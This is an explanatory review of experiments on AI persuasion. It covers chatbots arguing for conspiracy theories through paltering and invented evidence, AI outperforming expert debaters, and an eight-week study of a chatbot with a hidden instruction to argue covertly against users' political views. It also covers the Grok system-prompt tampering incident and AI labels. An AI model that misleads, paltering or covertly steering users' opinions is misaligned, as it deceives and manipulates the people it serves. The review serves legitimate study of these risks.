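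The model still raised belief by 4.6 points, mostly with true statements. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. The researchers call this paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points under the truth instruction and by about 11 points in the first two experiments. A fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line may find nothing to correct, just as the shortened review of the Samsung tablet contained no false sentence.

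In the fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, the researchers allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence but left the models' own safeguards in place. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
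| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 seldom followed the instruction to mislead. It refused in 15.6% of cases and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people assigned to be misled by it ended up believing the theory less. Developers can build this behaviour into a capable chatbot, as OpenAI did, but the results for the other three models show that they had not generally done so. Among those three, the model that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, which again suggests that a ban on falsehoods would not be enough.

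### What people would post

When a model is free to lie, it seems to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as much, on average, as it weakens it. Instructing the model to be accurate makes it better at weakening belief than at strengthening it, because most of the theories discussed are false and there is less true material to support them. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

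In the fourth experiment, models changed what people would post publicly more when they argued against a conspiracy theory than when they argued for it. People wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. After a model had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which was just short of statistically significant. Gemini's arguments for the theory produced no reliable change.

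Costello and colleagues found about a threefold advantage when they counted only conversations in which the model argued as instructed. Across all conversations the advantage was 28-fold, but those include many in which GPT-5.2 argued for the wrong side.

The most likely reason is that people may entertain a doubtful idea privately but hesitate to endorse it publicly, since being wrong can damage their reputation. Consistent with this, the advantage was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's position. If this advantage holds outside the experiment, a chatbot that spreads a false theory would persuade more people than its effect on social media suggests, and those people would do less to spread it further.

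Nobody published anything, though, and all the participants started out unsure. Committed believers may worry less about their reputation, particularly in a group where everyone believes the theory. Caution about posting also does little to prevent harm when people act on a belief in private, for example by refusing a vaccine.

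## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Costello and colleagues suspected that people with comparable evidence could weaken a conspiracy belief about as well as their chatbot did, but their experiments didn't test human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers, paid them to win, and compared how well they and chatbots changed strangers' opinions. The paper's November 2026 version covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

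### The contestants and their pay

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a partner who argued for the statement, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

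The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told all of them to rely on facts and evidence.

The first human group was 132 members of the public. To find better persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which statements they could argue best, and every other group argued the same ones. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

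The four best persuaders in each of the last three groups won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
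| Elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by nearly 13 points in this analysis. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

The researchers found no sign that even the best individual human persuaders matched the AI. They estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, because each person had too few conversations to measure their skill precisely. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone could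 produce.

### An AI that writes as slowly as a person

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held one version of the AI to the debaters' length and speed by delaying each reply by about 92 seconds and giving the models a target length. The models followed the target only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day, lowering it if earlier replies had run long, to bring the overall average back to about 51 words.

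When the AI was restricted to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had by then received eight hours of coaching (difference 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the same debaters by 4.1 points. People exchanged as many turns with the restricted AI as with the unrestricted one, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from having more turns. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

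Coaching raised the debaters' effect on opinions by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% CI −0.5 to +2.5). The 43 debaters who returned could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

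Go professionals improved after superhuman programs appeared, but they had years to practise and could copy the programs' moves. Even a debater who understands exactly why a chatbot's 294-word reply works can't match its speed, because no person can type that much in a second.

### Raising money for charity

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

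Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is based on the ratio of these increases, 3.2, not the ratio of total donations. In an earlier version, the figure was nearly three. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between Claude and the canvassers (95% CI 11.3 to 18.1) is more dependable.

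Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy. The canvassers had to work by text, without the voice and physical presence they could use with a donor in person.

### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier and larger study helps explain why longer replies persuaded more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. The table gives the average gain from each way of making a model more persuasive. Before these changes, typical effects were 7 to 11 points.

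| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3, not reliable |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

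The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made a small open model, which might run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Ordinary post-training also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point gain the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

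Personalisation helped less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others with nine further details such as age and party. The gain never exceeded one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had also found that messages tailored by GPT-4 did no better than generic ones. But any chatbot can respond to what a person writes, so even one that knows nothing about the user in advance does some tailoring.

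The researchers explain much of the rest by information density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to use facts produced the most claims and the largest change in opinion, while moral appeals did worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models.

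The experiment with the slow AI tests this explanation more directly. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. With 25 fewer claims at 0.30 points each, the AI should have lost 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2. Later claims therefore probably add less than early ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues get a close fit with a curve that flattens as the number of claims rises.

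The number of claims does not fully explain the results, though. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The slow AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen better claims or explained them better.

### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The share fell when the researchers told the models to use information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with that instruction and 78% otherwise, and GPT-4.5 showed similar declines. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

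David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for enough facts will "run out of good ones". The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

False claims did not put people off either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05), so people are unlikely to notice whether a persuasive chatbot is accurate. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a chatbot can be persuasive without being inaccurate.

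### Differences between models

The instruction to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in conversations about a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. It measured the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, so its figures are not comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

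On immigration, chatbots raised that percentage by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, whereas the chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, so the comparison measures the effect of the format as much as the effect of who wrote the arguments.

The table shows the results for the four newer models, tested in November 2025.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
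|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +17.4 | +20.3 |
| GPT-5 | +20.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | +15.9 | +13.6 |
| Grok 4 | +10.4 | +13.7 |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the instruction helped Claude and Grok but hurt GPT. The drop for GPT is the most convincing of these results, because GPT-4.1 also showed a drop in the first experiment. The gains for Claude and Grok are well within the margin of error.

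The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions changed no more in conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers than in others. They changed most where the chatbot urged people to act, for example to call a state representative, and GPT-5 did this especially often when told only to persuade. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person already seems to agree, so the suggestion may not have caused the change. The result for sources and numbers doesn't contradict the *Science* study outright, because rating their use differs from counting claims. But it shows that telling a model to be informative is an unreliable way to make it more persuasive.

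Claude models did best in this comparison, in the 2026 contest with human experts, and at promoting conspiracy theories. Grok 4 came last in this comparison but second at promoting conspiracy theories, so the ranking depends at least partly on the task.

### Whether conversation matters

In the *Science* study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their May 2024 experiment had 3,681 American participants. A control group heard about board games, while GPT-4 tried to change the others' views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. One group read a generic message and another read one tailored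 to their background and views. A third group had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a six-turn interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds.

The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The generic message worked about as well as the tailored message and the argument, and the interview often had the smallest effect. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points.

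The amount of information the AI gave could explain both results. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument each participant received, and the summaries were much the same in every version. Their conversations therefore seem to have spread one case over six turns. In the *Science* study, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the model time to add material that would not fit into 200 words. The interview's weak performance fits this explanation, because the researchers had told the model not to introduce new arguments. The slow AI's result fits too, because it kept its full number of turns but lost almost a third of its effect when it had to write less.

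On this view, conversation persuades mainly because it can provide more information and answer a person's objections, and taking turns adds little by itself. The two studies also differed in their models, issues and countries, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as giving one group a conversation and another a single text containing the same claims. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI's persuasiveness relative to humans did not differ significantly between single messages and conversations, but it had only eight cases of one format and four of the other.

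### How much style adds

If the amount of information explains most of a chatbot's advantage, its recognisable style may add little. Several attempts to find an effect of wording have failed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, linked part of an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders to words expressing strong conviction, such as "completely". But in the 2026 contest, the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won. It also hedged less, but adjusting for both differences did not reduce its lead.

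In Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* (2025), messages that GPT-4 wrote in the language of a reader's own party were no more persuasive overall than its ordinary messages. Both kinds matched or beat messages by political consultants. In 71% of their conversations, the people who faced the AI in 2026 said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

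Still, the researchers tested only some features of style, and in the *Science* study the number of claims did not explain more than half of the variation between versions. Chen, Kalla and Le found that opinions changed less when a chatbot openly rebutted the person, which suggests that the way an argument is delivered can make it less persuasive. The debaters also tied with a chatbot that made far more claims, so skill in choosing and presenting claims may matter too.

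A reader who skims a long reply full of figures may conclude that the case is strong without taking in any particular fact. Hackenburg and colleagues could not rule this out, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. To separate the effect of claims from that of length, an experiment would have to vary the number of claims while keeping replies the same length.

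### Voters in three elections

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin and colleagues tested this in a *Nature* study published on the same day as the *Science* paper. They had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

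Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News instead reports that the pro-Trump chatbot produced the larger shift and that the smaller shift was 2.3 points. Waldron also reports that chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

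The largest effect came from conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Fewer people may have had a firm view on that measure, whereas many Americans had probably settled their opinion of Trump long before the experiment. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

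In the American experiment, few people changed how they planned to vote. Argyle, who was not involved in the study, told Science News that a chatbot can make someone feel warmer towards the opposing candidate, but "doesn't change your view of your own candidate". A person's rating of a candidate can therefore shift by several points without changing their vote.

### Months later, and outside a paid study

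Researchers took most of these measurements within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their first three experiments, five to ten months after they had talked to a human or an AI. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

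The AI's effect on opinions therefore lasted longer than the human one, but only about a seventh of it remained. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Belief in conspiracy theories had not recovered two months after a chatbot argued against them. People may hear new arguments about public policy more often than new support for a particular conspiracy theory, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

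The conditions of the 2026 contest also favoured the AI. The contest used only text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared passages or type while waiting for a reply. They were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

All the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to give a conversation their attention. In Waldron's article, Rand calls getting people to engage with a political chatbot at all "a high bar to clear". Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a meal has not agreed to a 14-minute argument about public policy. A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks could do so only when its topic came up.

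## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

A company that runs a chatbot can change its instructions so that answers about jobs or taxes also include an argument for or against a policy, even if users never agreed to a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far such a change would shift opinions. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 people to use it, and had it argue covertly against some users' views on one economic policy.

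### An assistant with a hidden goal

The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on the model DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a document describing their preferences, so the new one had some information about them from the start.

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants completed paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. This gave them time to get used to it, as they would with a commercial product. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

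Of the 3,196 people who stayed active enough to qualify, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 to three groups. The covert group (1,422 people) used the altered chatbot for eight weeks, and the control group (1,106) used an unaltered one. The remaining 632 people also used the unaltered chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

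The policy was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person. Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. American politicians seldom discuss it, so many voters have no settled view. It also relates to work, money and automation, which gives a chatbot many chances to mention it. Some AI developers are also interested in the policy, so a company might want to promote it.

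The altered chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. The researchers told it to mention the policy only when a conversation touched on a related subject, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. If a supporter asked whether AI might replace accountants, for example, the chatbot would answer, mention that some people propose regular payments to everyone as a response, and add a reason to doubt that this would work. A second model checked each mention, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

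### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, participants answered three questions about guaranteed income on five-point scales. The table shows how far each treatment moved them towards the chatbot's side, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All three questions, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
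| The same shift in scale points | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments. The interval for the covert effect just includes zero, so it is statistically significant only on the one-sided test that the researchers registered in advance.

For the last row, Velez and colleagues treated one question as a yes-or-no vote. They counted support as a yes and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a no. The 21 points therefore include supporters who became neutral as well as those who changed sides.

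Surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building up. They included only one of the three questions and could have missed a small change, but they make a large cumulative effect unlikely.

The timing of the final survey favoured the open conversation. Participants gave their ratings straight after it, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier. Such effects can fade considerably within a month, as they did in the *Science* study of political persuasion. Velez and colleagues dropped a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted.

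### How often the subject came up

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. When an experiment pays people to discuss a policy, it guarantees that they receive the message.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to the chatbot's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They did this for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. The researchers estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

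The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, or about 2.2 such conversations per person. If these had been spread randomly among the participants, about 89% would have had at least one. Only 60% did, so the conversations were concentrated among fewer people, presumably because some people talk to a chatbot about work and money far more than others do.

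The chatbot had few openings and left most of them unused. A classifier judged about 18 of each participant's conversations suitable for mentioning the policy, but in the covert group the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of these. Mentioning it more often could have reached more people, but with a greater risk of arousing suspicion.

Most other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to argue its position. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

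People don't often discuss politics with commercial chatbots either. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower definition of politics, under which about half a percent of conversations in April and May were political. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

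Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade voters. But the share of conversations about politics rises when people are about to vote. Free Systems estimates that holding a primary election in May raised the share of political conversations in a state by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day in November. More than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share.

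People were also much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where they may not have a firm opinion. The largest effect in the earlier election experiments came from a ballot measure. A biased chatbot might therefore have its best chance to sway voters in the few days before a vote and in contests that get little attention. The covert experiment ended five weeks before Election Day, so it could not test this.

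### How little each mention did

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the altered instructions affected only the people who received such an argument, the whole group's average shift must have come from them:

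0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If these people had moved as far as those who had the open conversation, the group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the arguments cut it further to 0.07 SD, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely persuasive conversations arise in ordinary use, but by this arithmetic, the weakness of the mentions reduced the effect more than their rarity did. The 0.07 estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14, but even the upper end is less than half of 0.36.

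In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come largely from supplying a lot of information, so a sentence or two in an answer about something else should be much less persuasive. Arguments against basic income also tended to acknowledge its benefits first. This may be why the covert chatbot moved supporters by only 0.022 SD, compared with 0.057 SD for opponents, although the open conversation moved supporters more.

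More exposure did not measurably increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of participants with the highest predictions then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the lowest averaged 0.78. The two groups' opinions moved by similar amounts. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because the average effect was so small that even a doubling would have been hard to detect.

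Recent exposure may have mattered more. About 24% of respondents had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, and among them the covert chatbot had an effect of 0.099 SD. Adjusting for those who never received an argument raises this to 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers did not choose this group at random, and they looked for the pattern only after seeing the data. Still, the pattern suggests that an argument made in passing has some effect that soon fades.

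### When people had to discuss the subject

A poor instruction or an unpersuasive model could also have produced a small effect. To check the models, Velez and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,000 people, some of whom had one open conversation about basic income. DeepSeek moved them by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD, so both models could be persuasive. In the main experiment, only 28% of participants used Claude at all during the eight weeks, so most of the covert arguments probably came from DeepSeek, the less persuasive model.

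The researchers had also tested covert persuasion on another subject during the first four weeks. They randomly assigned participants a chatbot instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, without telling them about the instructions. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. Attitudes in the first group were 0.168 SD more favourable than in the second. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, about 60% of the original effect, and by about nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

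Hiding the chatbot's purpose therefore did not stop it from persuading people who were discussing the subject itself. But the test doesn't show that the basic income instruction would have worked equally well if the subject had come up more often, because the social media chatbot wasn't limited to one or two sentences. The researchers also told it to make the full case for the benefits, avoid volunteering any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence.

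This side experiment resembles another way a company could influence its users, by slanting the answers they get when they ask about a subject. The people who read one-sided search summaries or wrote with a slanted autocomplete were also already paying attention to the topic. A commenter on the Free Systems article argues that voters presumably ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers might affect them more than the same information would affect people who hadn't asked. The main experiment did not test this. Most people never ask about a given policy, so fewer would receive such answers, but each answer could contain much more argument than a passing mention.

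### What users noticed

Even the restrained chatbot made some people suspicious. On five-point scales, the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). The open conversation raised the same ratings by more than ten times as much, measured in standard deviations, so most people in the covert group probably noticed little or nothing.

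The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Its members trusted the chatbot about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone to hold ten conversations a week, so the message counts can't show whether people would have stopped using a chatbot they weren't paid to use.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people effectively without being noticed. Raising politics more often or arguing harder might change more opinions, but it would be more obvious and could drive users away. As a rough test, the researchers used the instruction for open persuasion to generate new replies to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations. Software trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the new ones on average.

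A much less subtle alteration came in May 2025, when for a few hours Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that Grok did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic.

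A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable evidence, but xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation. The company called the change unauthorised and reversed it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the person responsible got around its review process. The company also promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

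The episode shows how quickly one change to a prompt can alter what a chatbot tells the public, and how easily users notice a clumsy change. It provides little evidence about how often people detect subtle changes, because a change that nobody noticed would not have made the news.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. This should work well for a chatbot that gives everyone the same slant, but it could miss one that argues only with certain users, or that argues opposite sides with different people, as the chatbot in the experiment did.

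### Whether a determined company could do more

Velez and colleagues argue that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, and that researchers should also measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly considers persuading people the "easy" part and getting their attention the hard part.

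Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the 2026 midterm elections. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages, which supports Simon's point about attention. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed within a polling error of that size, and an advertisement can't answer a voter's questions as a chatbot can.

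The experiment's design should have made covert persuasion easier in several ways. The researchers chose a subject on which people were likely to have weak opinions, paid participants to keep using the chatbot, and added features that encouraged them to talk about the economy. They expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue. The chatbot also always argued against the user's view, whereas a company promoting one policy would spend much of its effort on people who already supported it and whose views could shift less.

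The study's design may also have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers tested only one issue and used a deliberately cautious instruction. They did not train the models to be more persuasive or have software pick the most persuasive of several replies, as the *Science* study did. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many related subjects, or have it draw on biased sources. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

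The participants had also used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, whereas a person may use a commercial one for years. They knew they were in a study, and the researchers had told them beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

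## Labels and warnings that tell people about the AI

The notice in the eight-week experiment did not tell people when the chatbot was arguing with them. Lawmakers have mostly favoured a simpler disclosure, a label stating that AI produced a text. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels on some content, and members of the US Congress proposed similar rules in 2023. These labels may not make the text any less persuasive.

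### A label that most people believed

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people had firm views on the four policies, which included paying college athletes and importing medicines. The researchers randomly presented the same message as "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", as the work of a human policy expert, or simply as information.

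Support rose by an average of 9.74 points, and the labels made no reliable difference. The message with the AI label moved people 1.04 points less than the message with the human label (95% CI −2.89 to +0.80) and 0.11 points more than the message with no label (−1.73 to +1.96). The comparison with no label matters more for the proposed laws, because human writing would usually be unlabeled under them. The confidence interval for that comparison rules out the AI label reducing the average shift by more than about a fifth.

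Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. But 31% of those who saw no label assumed that AI had written the message, so a label would have given them less new information. The AI label also described the model as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. A label without that description might have had more effect.

Labels do seem to work on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in what an AI-generated image implied. The reductions were 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A realistic photograph is evidence mainly because a camera recorded something, so learning that AI made the image removes a reason to believe it. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes gives less reason to doubt it, because the argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

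### When people think they are talking to a human

Labels on a conversation partner have produced less consistent results. Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they would discuss a doubtful belief with an AI, and told others that they would discuss it with an expert. The label made no reliable difference. However, among those told to expect an expert, only 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

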